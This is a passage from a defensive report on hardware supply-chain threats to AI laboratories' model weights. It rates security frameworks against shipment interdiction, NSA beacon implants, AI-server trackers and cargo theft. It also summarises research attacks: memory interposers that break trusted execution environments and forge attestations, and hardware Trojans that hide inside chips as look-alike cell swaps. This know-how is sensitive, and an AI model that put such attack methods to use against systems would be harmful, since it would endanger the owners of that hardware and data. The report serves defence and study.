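If each question counts equally, Supplier A looks safer despite failing every question about shipping, because shipping has fewer questions and so gets only 15% of the weight. If each category counts equally, Supplier B looks much safer. When finances and factory security share the remaining weight equally, Supplier B moves ahead once shipping has more than about 17% of the weight. Strong finances can therefore hide weak shipping security, most likely when nobody has deliberately set the weights.

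MITRE's tool reports how many risks the assessor has covered and the range of possible final scores, which is useful but cannot correct bad weights. Suppose Supplier A refuses to answer the six shipping questions. With equal weight for each question, its score would range from 5% to 20%, better than Supplier B's 25% even in the worst case. With equal weight for each category, the range would be 4% to 37%, and the laboratory could see that it did not yet know which supplier was safer.

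The System of Trust's top-level radar chart would not reveal Supplier A's problem because shipping has no axis of its own. Transport and packaging are two of the nine categories inside malicious taint. If all nine counted equally, a supplier that failed every question in those two and passed the rest would score only 22% on malicious taint. The buyer would have to open the second level of charts to see the failure.

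A simpler remedy is to decide in advance which risks would rule a supplier out. MITRE calls these risks showstoppers. A laboratory might refuse to buy from any company that will not use tamper-evident packaging or disclose its delivery route, however profitable the company is.

### Evidence about a supplier and evidence about a crate

MITRE expects the answers to come from several sources. Public ones include company filings, sanctions lists and news of indictments. Suppliers can fill in questionnaires, and certificates from outside auditors can answer some questions about their facilities or staff. A company may also have its own experience of the supplier. Some governments can use law enforcement and intelligence records, but an AI laboratory would normally see classified intelligence only if an agency chose to share it.

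These sources are not equally useful for assessing hardware attacks. Financial information is easy to get and check, and the financial measures use it well, with numerical thresholds for profits, debts and late payments. The risk factor on lawsuits alone has 12 measures. Shipping practices are mostly private, so a laboratory has to send someone to look or rely on the supplier, which has a reason to describe its warehouses favourably. If a team starts with public data, as MITRE suggests, and runs short of time, its assessment may be mostly about finance.

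Even accurate answers, like a supplier's certificate, describe normal practice, not what happened to a particular shipment. The answers would stay the same if an intelligence service diverted a crate without the supplier noticing.

Averages are also misleading when an attacker chooses the victim. Suppose a supplier ships 10,000 crates in a year and an attacker tampers with one of the 20 going to an AI laboratory. Then 99.99% of the supplier's crates are clean, but only 95% of those the laboratory receives are. The supplier branch partly allows for this with a category for suppliers that attackers may target because of their customers. The laboratory could learn from that category that its orders make a supplier more attractive to attackers, but could not use it to identify the tampered crate.

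The System of Trust can include evidence about a particular delivery if the buyer collects it. MITRE lists direct assessment of goods as a source of evidence, and many of the counterfeit measures require someone to examine the part. A laboratory could therefore rate its suppliers before buying and answer the product questions again when the goods arrive. A good supplier rating would not justify skipping the check on delivery.

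### Little published evidence of use

The most detailed account of the System of Trust in use is still that of the first of four pilots from late 2020. MITRE rated 11 companies on 26 risk factors, using 52 questions and no weights. Martin evidently described the same assessment in 2022, saying that the companies made components for internet-connected devices and were critical to one of MITRE's sponsors.

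Martin gives results for three of the companies. None showed signs of undue external influence, but Company 10 stood out because it had financial problems and security weaknesses that could make it a route for attacks on its customers. A buyer could use that finding to ask for improvements or choose another company.

The pilot showed that assessors could answer a small set of questions and get ratings that distinguished between suppliers, and MITRE called it a proof of concept. It used only public data and covered only supplier categories, so it did not test the chapters on malicious taint and counterfeits. The published results include the ratings but no check of whether Company 10 later caused its customers more trouble than the others did.

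The 2025 process paper seems to draw on a more recent project, since it marks some steps as completed, but it gives no ratings. In an article published by the Object Management Group (2024), MITRE and Boeing staff proposed using the System of Trust to assess aeronautics suppliers. The article also discusses NASA's work on the cost of supply changes to Boeing and Airbus, which concerns disruption more than tampering.

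Companies have also shown interest by joining the System of Trust community group, which had more than 30 members by the time BSI (2023), the standards company, announced that it had joined. Membership shows that an organisation wants to influence the framework or learn about it, but a purchase that the framework changed would be stronger evidence of its use.

The public tool is also limited. MITRE's *Risk Model Manager (RMM)* describes a prototype in which assessors can record answers and review scores, but outsiders can only read the catalogue and view profiles. MITRE's *Risk Model Manager Access Registration Form* still included this restriction in May 2026. MITRE says that assessments quickly become sensitive, so organisations should keep them on their own systems. This is sensible, but it means a laboratory has to build its own scoring spreadsheet and may repeat the mistake in the two-supplier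 example.

### The case for a common vocabulary

MITRE's best argument for the System of Trust is that it would give organisations a common basis for assessing risks, which would be useful even without the scores. They currently use different lists of risks and different ways of assessing them, so they have trouble comparing results. One department may reject a supplier for a reason that another has never considered. A supplier may have to answer the same question in a dozen forms, or may not know what its customers want.

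A shared list would help with all of this. If two laboratories used the same measure to record whether a server maker inspects incoming parts, they could compare the answers directly. The server maker could prepare its evidence once and put the same question to its own suppliers. New staff could learn one set of terms. MITRE already runs a similar project, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives known software flaws standard numbers used throughout the security industry.

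The list can be useful in this way without being complete, and MITRE's *Terms of Use* says that MITRE doesn't claim it is complete. In an interview quoted in MITRE's *News*, Martin called the list a "common departure point" and said that buyers need not address every risk. He also wants assessors to keep the data behind each decision so that they can defend and revisit it later. A laboratory that discovered an implant could then check its old assessments for other suppliers that used the same warehouse or subcontractor, provided it had recorded those details.

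MITRE also has to connect its terms to those in existing lists of supply-chain risks. At a 2023 summit, it demonstrated preliminary results from matching the System of Trust to the US Defense Department's classification of these risks. Such matching could spare a defence supplier a second assessment.

However, two laboratories that customise the System of Trust with different profiles may be unable to compare their scores, even if both use it correctly. In the two-supplier example, the same answers gave Supplier A a score of 20% or 37%, depending on the weights. The laboratories would do better to exchange the answers and supporting evidence, although suppliers may object because a detailed list of gaps in their shipping security would also help an attacker.

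## AI servers intercepted in shipment

The System of Trust's chapter on tampering has one question about transport, although the strongest public evidence of outsiders reaching AI servers comes from shipments. The best-documented case is from Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), which reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI servers. Whoever hid the trackers had physical access to the servers, though the aim was to catch smugglers and nobody has suggested that the authorities were after model weights.

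### Trackers in the packaging and in the servers

Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters that the authorities tracked only selected shipments, which were already under investigation because they seemed likely to end up illegally in China. Five more people in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro, whose servers contained NVIDIA and AMD chips. Reuters named none of the seven. Together, their accounts are more convincing than one would expect from anonymous sources, because two of the five were resellers in China who dealt in restricted chips and had their own reasons to look for trackers.

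The trackers were usually in the packaging, but two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips that had large trackers on the outside of the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. Some of the trackers were about as big as a smartphone. The devices inside the servers matter most for an AI laboratory, because anyone who can open a server to hide a tracker could presumably add something else.

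The resellers found the trackers by searching the equipment. Smugglers evidently expected trackers. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of two people whose California company, ALX Solutions, had allegedly exported GPUs to China without licences since 2022. An affidavit quotes a message telling one of the two to look carefully for a tracker on a batch of servers with NVIDIA H200 chips. The message does not show that those servers contained one.

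These searches are weak evidence that a buyer would find an implant. A tracker in a crate is fairly bulky because it needs a battery and a radio, whereas a chip on a motherboard can be smaller because it can draw power from the server. The resellers also didn't know how many trackers they had missed.

The supply-chain sources could not identify who installed the trackers or where on the route they did it. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers against chip smuggling, or when they started. Not knowing the location is the biggest problem for a defender, because guarding a warehouse does not protect a crate that someone opens at an airport.

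### Replies, prosecutions and a proposed law

The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, did not respond. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to track its products. Super Micro would not discuss its security practices. NVIDIA declined to comment at first. A version of the story published a day later, Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), includes the company's statement that it does not install secret trackers in its products. None of these replies contradicts the story, since Reuters did not report that the manufacturers had installed anything.

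The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* noted that the government had not officially confirmed the practice. No confirmation seems to have followed, so the claim still depends on good reporting from anonymous sources.

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) describes a smuggling scheme that prosecutors value at about $2.5 billion. A former contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges and the company is not a defendant. According to the indictment, the group set up dummy servers to fool auditors and used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to them. This matters to buyers because an interceptor who swaps a part could move the original's label to the replacement just as easily.

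Congress may replace some of this secret tracking with an open requirement. Three chip measures could be added to the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

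Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The bill would probably do even less about tampering in transit. A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot report its location. If someone tampered with the server overnight and sent it on, the chip would still report the correct address once the laboratory switched it on.

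### The NSA's interceptions

An older case is better documented because the interceptors described it themselves. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how NSA staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on its way to their targets and took it to a secret location. There they installed "beacon implants", repackaged the equipment and put it back in transit. The article ranks these operations among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit, because they put an access point inside networks that were hard to enter any other way. Edward Snowden leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014.

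One of the targets was Syria's state telecoms company. Several months after an interception, a beacon contacted the NSA, which used it to explore the network. The NSA had known that the equipment was for the company's internet backbone, but not that the mobile network used the same backbone. Soon the NSA was automatically copying call records, including who had called whom and where they were. Of the known cases, this is the closest to a theft of model weights by interdiction, because the interceptors took data from the buyer.

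The NSA could intercept equipment without it passing through the United States. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of the Snowden documents, describes a 2013 slide about equipment that a target had ordered from a manufacturer in China for a network carrying classified calls. The NSA studied in detail how the target bought its hardware, then intercepted the order overseas and added beacons.

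The Intercept (2014) noted that the 2010 article did not explain how the NSA got hold of the packages, and that other documents suggested undercover agents in the field might have done some of the work. The documents therefore don't show whether any freight company helped.

Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* observed that a photograph with the 2010 article shows people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, a network equipment maker. Cisco denied working with any government to weaken its products, and its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to ask for new standards of conduct for the NSA. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* concluded that the leaked material identified no specific product, technique or vulnerability. The company could only advise customers to secure their networks and monitor traffic.

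By March 2015 Cisco was also disguising some deliveries, according to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). Its security chief, John Stewart, said it shipped equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected with them. Miller's catalogue had suggested a similar practice. Cisco had also looked for spy chips in its routers and found none, but Stewart conceded it did not know what they would look like.

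How much a disguised address helps depends on how many similar boxes are on the road. If a supplier ships N crates, n of them to the laboratory, and an attacker alters m crates at random, the expected number of altered crates that reach the laboratory is

E = m × n / N

In the earlier example, the supplier ships 10,000 crates a year, 20 of them to the laboratory. If an attacker alters five crates at random, the expected number reaching the laboratory is 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance of success. An attacker who knows the addresses can alter five crates that are all going to the laboratory. This calculation overstates how well disguise protects AI laboratories, because few customers buy whole racks of accelerators and an order for hundreds of them is hard to mistake for another customer's. Disguise should work better for network cards and spare motherboards.

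### Access to a crate and theft of weights

The two cases show that a state can reach computing equipment in transit, open it and send it on. If Reuters' sources are right about the Dell shipment, this includes AI servers.

Criminals can also steal AI servers in shipment. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a supply-chain security executive who says that gangs have recruited drivers and warehouse operators and know where the valuable goods are. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million of NVIDIA chips from a California warehouse within a day of their scheduled delivery to Super Micro. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves have stolen over $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026, sometimes by faking GPS signals. A security escort may not prevent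 theft. Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) quotes a second-hand account of two robberies in which other cars hit the security vehicles and forced them to stop. People cited by TechSpot say the truck drivers may have been involved, but the cases are unresolved.

These thieves kept what they took, so the buyers soon knew that something was wrong. An interceptor who wants to install an implant has to return the server without arousing suspicion. The robberies are good evidence that criminals can find and seize AI hardware, but almost no evidence that they can install an implant and return the server unnoticed.

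None of the cases described here involved model weights. A new server contains none, and the trackers reported only a location. To steal weights, an interceptor would need an implant that got through the checks on arrival, worked inside the laboratory's network and reached either the weights or the keys protecting them. The Syrian operation achieved something similar against a telecoms company, which makes stealing weights this way plausible. However, call records are much smaller than the weights of a leading model, and the equipment intercepted in that operation was meant to carry network traffic.

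The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. In a secret 2009 report quoted by The Intercept, US intelligence agencies admitted that they knew little about attempts to compromise supply chains, largely because they could not reliably detect them. The Intercept still judged such attacks rare compared with ordinary hacking. The NSA itself reserved them for "isolated or complex networks", which a well-defended AI laboratory may have.

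### Ratings for interdiction

The ratings below show how well each framework deals with an interception like the NSA's, in which someone opens a server in transit, alters or replaces a part and sends the server on. A rating is "good" if a laboratory could use what the framework offers largely unchanged, "fair" if the laboratory would have to add something important, and "poor" if the framework offers little or nothing.

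| Coverage question | CAPEC | SP 800-161 | System of Trust | Kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the attack? | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Does it place the attack in the equipment's life? | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Does it say what to do? | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Does it say which attacker that would stop? | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |

**Naming.** CAPEC-522 and its parent pattern together cover what the NSA did. SP 800-161 is more direct, because it lists this kind of interception as a threat. The System of Trust's closest risk factor concerns intercepted chips, so a laboratory would have to extend it to finished servers. The kill chain has no term that distinguishes an altered server from an infected email. A hidden tracker would be a harder test because it replaces nothing, and it would probably lower the ratings of CAPEC and SP 800-161 to "fair".

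CAPEC puts CAPEC-522 in its distribution stage, and SP 800-161 applies its controls to transport, storage and delivery. The System of Trust has categories for transport and packaging but lists the factor on intercepted chips under manufacturing, so someone looking for shipping risks may miss it. The kill chain's delivery step covers only the server's arrival, after the interception is over.

**Advice.** SP 800-161 recommends an action for the buyer at each point: hide the purchaser's identity, track the crates and inspect what arrives. Its advice on inspection is vague, so a reader who considers that the decisive step could reasonably rate it lower. CAPEC-522 also recommends inspection but offers nothing on disguising the buyer or watching the route. The System of Trust's transport question can alert the buyer to a risk, but it comes with no remedy. The kill chain does better here than its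 other ratings suggest, because the Syrian beacon had to contact the NSA over a network, and monitoring outbound connections might have exposed it. Cisco gave its customers similar advice.

**Attacker.** CAPEC does not specify whether a seal or a courier would stop a skilled attacker. The System of Trust includes questions about a supplier's links to foreign intelligence services, but someone who intercepts a shipment needs no link to the supplier. SP 800-161 has a form on which the buyer names the threat, but the buyer must then work out which controls would withstand it. The kill chain assumes a well-funded and persistent intruder, which fits the NSA. The kill chain's rating is generous because the model relies on intruders reusing their tools, and an intelligence agency could give each beacon its own internet address.

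### When the buyer's own government opens the crate

Both of the best-documented interceptors worked for the US government, and most leading AI laboratories are American, so those laboratories have to consider an interceptor with legal powers over their couriers and suppliers. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. Export enforcement agents today sometimes get a warrant and sometimes only administrative approval. They may ask a company for its consent if it is not a suspect, or install the tracker without telling the company.

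Much of the usual advice fails when a government intercepts the shipment under a warrant. A vetted courier has to obey the warrant, and investigators can probably obtain the sales records that a blind purchase hides from everyone else. The frameworks offer little help with this, partly because of their origins. NIST wrote SP 800-161 for federal agencies, so the customer is the US government itself, and MITRE also does much of its work for that government.

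A company can contest a government's open demand for its weights in court, but it would lose that chance if the government used an implant the company didn't know about. A hidden access point might also let in somebody other than the agency that installed it. A laboratory might reasonably decide not to worry despite these risks, because the reported trackers were for suspected smuggling and a government that wants a domestic company's weights can try to demand them openly.

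A laboratory also cannot easily tell whose device it has found. A foreign service could make an implant look like a police tracker, hoping the buyer would leave it alone. The sensible response is to keep weights and keys off the server until someone has explained the device, and to get legal advice before removing it.

For a laboratory outside the United States, the same interception is an attack by a foreign state. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over fears that its chips contained backdoors. NVIDIA strongly denied that they did.

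### Honest sellers who do not know

Dell's statement that it knew of no tracking initiative and Cisco's denial may well both be true. Stewart explained in CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* that Cisco loses control of a box once it hands it to DHL or FedEx. A carrier can also be honest and unaware of an interception if one warehouse employee lets somebody in at night.

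A seller may not know that a server was tampered with in shipment, which is a serious problem for any method that relies on asking the seller, including the System of Trust. A contract based on SP 800-161 can require the seller to report tampering, but the seller can report only what it has noticed.

Supplier questions work better when the supplier itself is the threat. According to The Intercept, French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and could read everything on them by 2004. German intelligence had set up front companies to get access to computer components. Questions about who owns a supplier might have exposed either operation, but they would not have helped Syria's telecoms company.

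To detect interdiction, the laboratory needs evidence that does not depend on what the seller or carrier knows, such as photographs of each board before packing or an electronic check of its parts on arrival. Opening a sample of crates is cheaper but can easily miss a single altered one. If exactly one of 20 crates contains an implant, a laboratory that opens five at random has a 25% chance of opening that crate. If its staff would recognise the implant only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to 12.5%.

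Some of Cisco's customers took the simpler precaution of driving to the distributor to collect their equipment. This removes the carrier from the last part of the journey, but the equipment can still be intercepted between the factory and the distributor.

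## Implants on circuit boards and memory

Customers who collect a server from the distributor still have to trust the factory that built its circuit boards. In the best-known allegation of tampering at that stage, Bloomberg Businessweek claimed in October 2018 that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Super Micro motherboards. Nobody has shown one of these chips to the public. There is much better evidence for a less famous kind of implant, a device placed on a server's memory connection. Researchers demonstrated three attacks using such devices in 2025.

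### The disputed Super Micro boards

Bloomberg reported that chips the size of a grain of rice were on boards that went into servers for Amazon, Apple and other large buyers. The chips allegedly spied on the servers' users and sent data to the Chinese military (Krebs, 2018). Bloomberg cited 17 sources and said almost 30 US companies were affected (Tech Monitor, 2018).

Amazon, Apple and Super Micro denied the main claims. The US Department of Homeland Security had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also sided with them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and within days published a follow-up about altered Super Micro hardware at a US telecoms company. In February 2021 it published a further report that added claims about malicious firmware, which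 Super Micro also denied.

In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Schneier (2018) thought the attack plausible but did not believe the story. He argued that if spies had altered motherboards in bulk, somebody would already have published a photograph of the chip. He also pointed out that there are easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor.

How much the missing photograph matters depends on how likely an affected company would be to find a chip and publish a picture of it. If 30 companies had altered boards and each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If each had only a 2% chance, because most would keep an embarrassing discovery to themselves, it would be about 55%. Years of silence since 2018 have strengthened Schneier's argument, and the story of mass tampering is probably wrong, at least as Bloomberg told it.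 Tampering with a handful of boards for one chosen customer would be much harder to rule out.

Schneier's point about easier methods is useful to defenders regardless of what happened at Super Micro. An attacker can change a board's firmware without soldering anything, and a buyer who responded to Bloomberg's story by only visually inspecting boards for extra chips would miss the change.

### Three attacks through the memory slot

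Many server processors can run a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts the program's data in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A TEE can also sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. A laboratory that rents servers could use one to hide its model weights from the cloud company's technicians.

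The three attacks of 2025, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, break this protection with an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The table includes the Intel processors listed in *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's security notice on all three attacks.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD with SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected data on Intel; got past AMD's fixes for an earlier attack |
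| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Worked out protected data from its encrypted form |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Extracted secret keys, including one behind Intel's attestations |

The equipment is cheap. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of Battering RAM at $50. The *TEE.fail* set-up (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used second-hand parts costing under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Defenders therefore have to consider skilled hobbyists as well as states, and companies that rely on TEEs can no longer argue, as they often did, that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

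WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the encrypted data is

c = E(K, a, m)

Here m is the original data, a is its address in memory, K is the processor's secret key and c is the encrypted value sent to the memory module. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same c. An observer who cannot decrypt c can still recognise it when it recurs, and can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to known data. If the data has only 16 possible values, the dictionary needs only 16 entries for each address. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover a signing key piece by piece while the processor was using it.

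In the Battering RAM attack, the interposer makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks. The attacker can then reach the victim's data through an address that the processor treats as separate.

TEE.fail needed more than a device in the memory slot. Intel's protections require at least eight memory modules, and the researchers could observe only one channel, so they modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also recorded the traffic with a logic analyser, test equipment that would be hard to hide in a server. An interceptor who fitted an interposer during shipment would still need control of the server's software and a way to collect the recordings. TEE.fail is good evidence that a dishonest data-centre operator could carry out such an attack, but weaker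 evidence that a hidden implant could do so unattended.

Battering RAM comes closer to an implant. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the attack's inventors work, suggested that maintenance staff could carry it out, as could a government with a surveillance programme like the one Edward Snowden revealed. The university also said the attack leaves no trace, presumably meaning after the attacker has removed the device, since anyone who pulled out the memory module before then should see it.

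### Forged attestations and the GPU

The most serious result for AI laboratories is that Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations for any machine, including one with no protection. They did this with a key they took from an up-to-date Intel machine with fully trusted status.

They then extended the deception to GPUs. NVIDIA's accelerators can produce their own attestations, but the researchers could present one from a different computer as if it were theirs. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's check. They exploited the weak link between the GPU's attestation and the machine that presented it, without extracting a key from the GPU or reading its memory.

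Suppose a laboratory keeps encrypted weights with a cloud company and releases the decryption key to any machine that passes attestation. An attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home and use a forged attestation to request the laboratory's key. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights. Inspecting all of the laboratory's own servers would reveal nothing, because the interposer was in the attacker's server. Limits on outgoing data would also help little, since a key takes almost no time to send.

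Chuang and colleagues suggest approving only specific processors known to be in secure locations. A laboratory that owns its servers could do this fairly easily by adding each processor's identity to the component inventory that SP 800-161 recommends. A laboratory that rents them would have to get the list from the cloud company and trust it.

The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside their TEEs. Breaking into one machine's protected memory gave them the key to the whole network's confidential data. If a laboratory used one key for all its servers, a single tampered server could expose every copy of the weights.

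None of the three attacks reached the accelerator's own memory, which has no slot for an interposer. Attaching instruments to that memory should be much harder, although *CloakLM* (2026) includes an attacker who does so. The weights there are a convenient target because they stay in large, continuous blocks and the accelerator reads them in a predictable order.

It may be more practical to attack the accelerator through the processor. NVIDIA's design joins the processor's TEE and the GPU into one protected area, and the protected program on the processor has full rights to configure the GPU, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). An attacker who can alter that program, as Battering RAM allows on older processors, may not need to probe the accelerator.

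### The chip makers' replies

The chip makers do not dispute the results, but they regard physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' security guarantees. Intel kept to this position after TEE.fail, and Arm took it after Battering RAM. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD announced that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), it announced the same for TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, Intel responded to Battering RAM by urging customers to protect their machines physically and noting that an encryption feature in some Xeon processors can provide additional protection.

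A software update would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption circuit in existing processors through microcode, the low-level code it can normally update. An earlier version of SGX for consumer computers mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so repeated data looked different each time. Intel dropped this method partly because it slowed the computer down. The later server version also protects up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes before. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

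The makers' position is reasonable for a laboratory with its own guarded data centre, because someone who can open the servers there has other ways to do damage. It is much less reasonable for a laboratory that rents servers and bought the protection to guard against the hosting company's staff. Still, the makers' notices are better than CAPEC or the System of Trust at identifying an attacker whom the product will not stop, so a buyer knows to look for another defence.

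### Searching a chip for altered cells

An attacker at a foundry could hide an implant inside a chip, where no technician would see it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether a microscope could find such an implant. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry names in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. Each chip consists of hundreds of thousands of standard cells, small blocks that each do a simple job such as a basic logical operation.

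One team made ten changes to the design files of each chip, adding four cells and replacing six. It left the chips themselves, which were already finished, unaltered. A second team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and searched for differences from the designs without knowing where they were. Changing the files instead of the chips does not affect the comparison, since a mismatch looks the same either way.

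| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) quotes Puschner as seeing "cause for cautious optimism". But the searchers missed half the replaced cells on the newest chip, the most worrying result, and that chip also produced most of the false alarms. Dust was part of the problem because a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells. The researchers hoped that a clean room and better microscopes would help.

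A laboratory could not use this method on its accelerators. Preparation destroys the chip by milling and etching away its back. The comparison also requires the chip's design files, which the customer does not have. If an attacker altered the design before the designer approved it, the files would contain the change, so the comparison would show no difference.

The chips in the experiment were also tiny. The 28 nm images covered about one square millimetre and took 36 hours. A large AI accelerator covers roughly 800 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years. The accelerator's smaller features would probably also require finer, slower imaging. Several faster microscopes could make imaging a whole accelerator practical for NVIDIA or a government, but not for someone checking a delivery.

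If an attacker changed the files or masks that a foundry uses to print a chip, every chip made from them carries the same change, so the designer can check them all by destroying one. An implant soldered onto a single motherboard is much easier to see, but checking one board doesn't show whether the next one has an implant.

### Replacements that look identical

Three years later, in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They averaged many examples of each kind of cell to remove noise. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. They claim fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their own results show fewer on only two. On the 65 nm chip, false alarms rose from 6 to more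 than 5,000.

Dorschel and colleagues then showed why a perfect score on this test is not very reassuring. The original experiment made changes at random positions, but a real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see. In the 28 nm cell set, five pairs of cells have identical via patterns but different functions. The 90 nm and 40 nm sets have one such pair each. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

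Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor by swapping two cells in its 28 nm version and three in its 65 nm version. With these swaps, the circuit that checks a program's privileges always grants permission, so any program could read secrets in protected memory. They tested the design in simulation but did not have it made. Ordinary use could reveal this backdoor, because programs would succeed at operations that should be blocked. A stealthier version that waited for a trigger would need many more changes.

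The 28 nm cells looked more alike on average than those of the other three generations. Dorschel and colleagues expect this trend to continue in newer chips, which would make swapped cells harder to detect in accelerators, but they had only one 28 nm set. More expensive imaging, which reveals chemical differences in the silicon, might distinguish some of the pairs. They assumed an attacker who only swaps standard cells, but a fully malicious foundry could make other changes. They think no practical defence would work against an attacker with no restrictions.

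The researchers' remedy is for the designer to tell the design software not to use the nine kinds of cell in the five look-alike pairs. An attacker could still insert one of them, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. In the researchers' 28 nm processor, this restriction increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%.

### Ratings for implants

These ratings use the same scale as those for interdiction. They cover chips added to boards, devices on the memory connection and altered cells inside chips, regardless of how the attacker got access.

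| Coverage question | CAPEC | SP 800-161 | System of Trust | Kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the attack? | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Does it place the attack in the equipment's life? | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Does it say what to do? | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Does it say which attacker that would stop? | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |

CAPEC has patterns for compromised motherboards, altered chip designs and tampering during repairs, and it sorts them by stage. The System of Trust lists maliciously altered chips as a risk and has a measure for whether a finished board does only what it should. But it has no measures for maintenance, when a technician could most easily fit an implant to a memory slot. SP 800-161 describes the threat of modified hardware in general terms, so a laboratory would have to work out the different kinds of implant itself.

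SP 800-161's rating for advice drops from "good" to "fair". Tracking a crate or hiding the buyer's name can prevent an interception, but neither helps to find an implant added at the factory, and the inspection control leaves the method to the buyer. The System of Trust's rating rises from "poor" because its counterfeit tests at least involve examining the part. A reader who wants remedies and not just questions could reasonably keep it at "poor".

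The kill chain is also less useful here than before. Monitoring the network might expose a chip that contacts its owner, but an attacker with a forged attestation receives the key through the laboratory's own procedure. A backdoor like the one Dorschel and colleagues designed sends nothing until someone uses it.

### Whether the recommended check would find the implant

A framework can include an implant without offering a way to detect it. For each kind of implant, the next table lists the closest entry and describes what would happen if a laboratory carried out the most relevant check.

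| Implant | Closest entry | Most relevant check | Would the check find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
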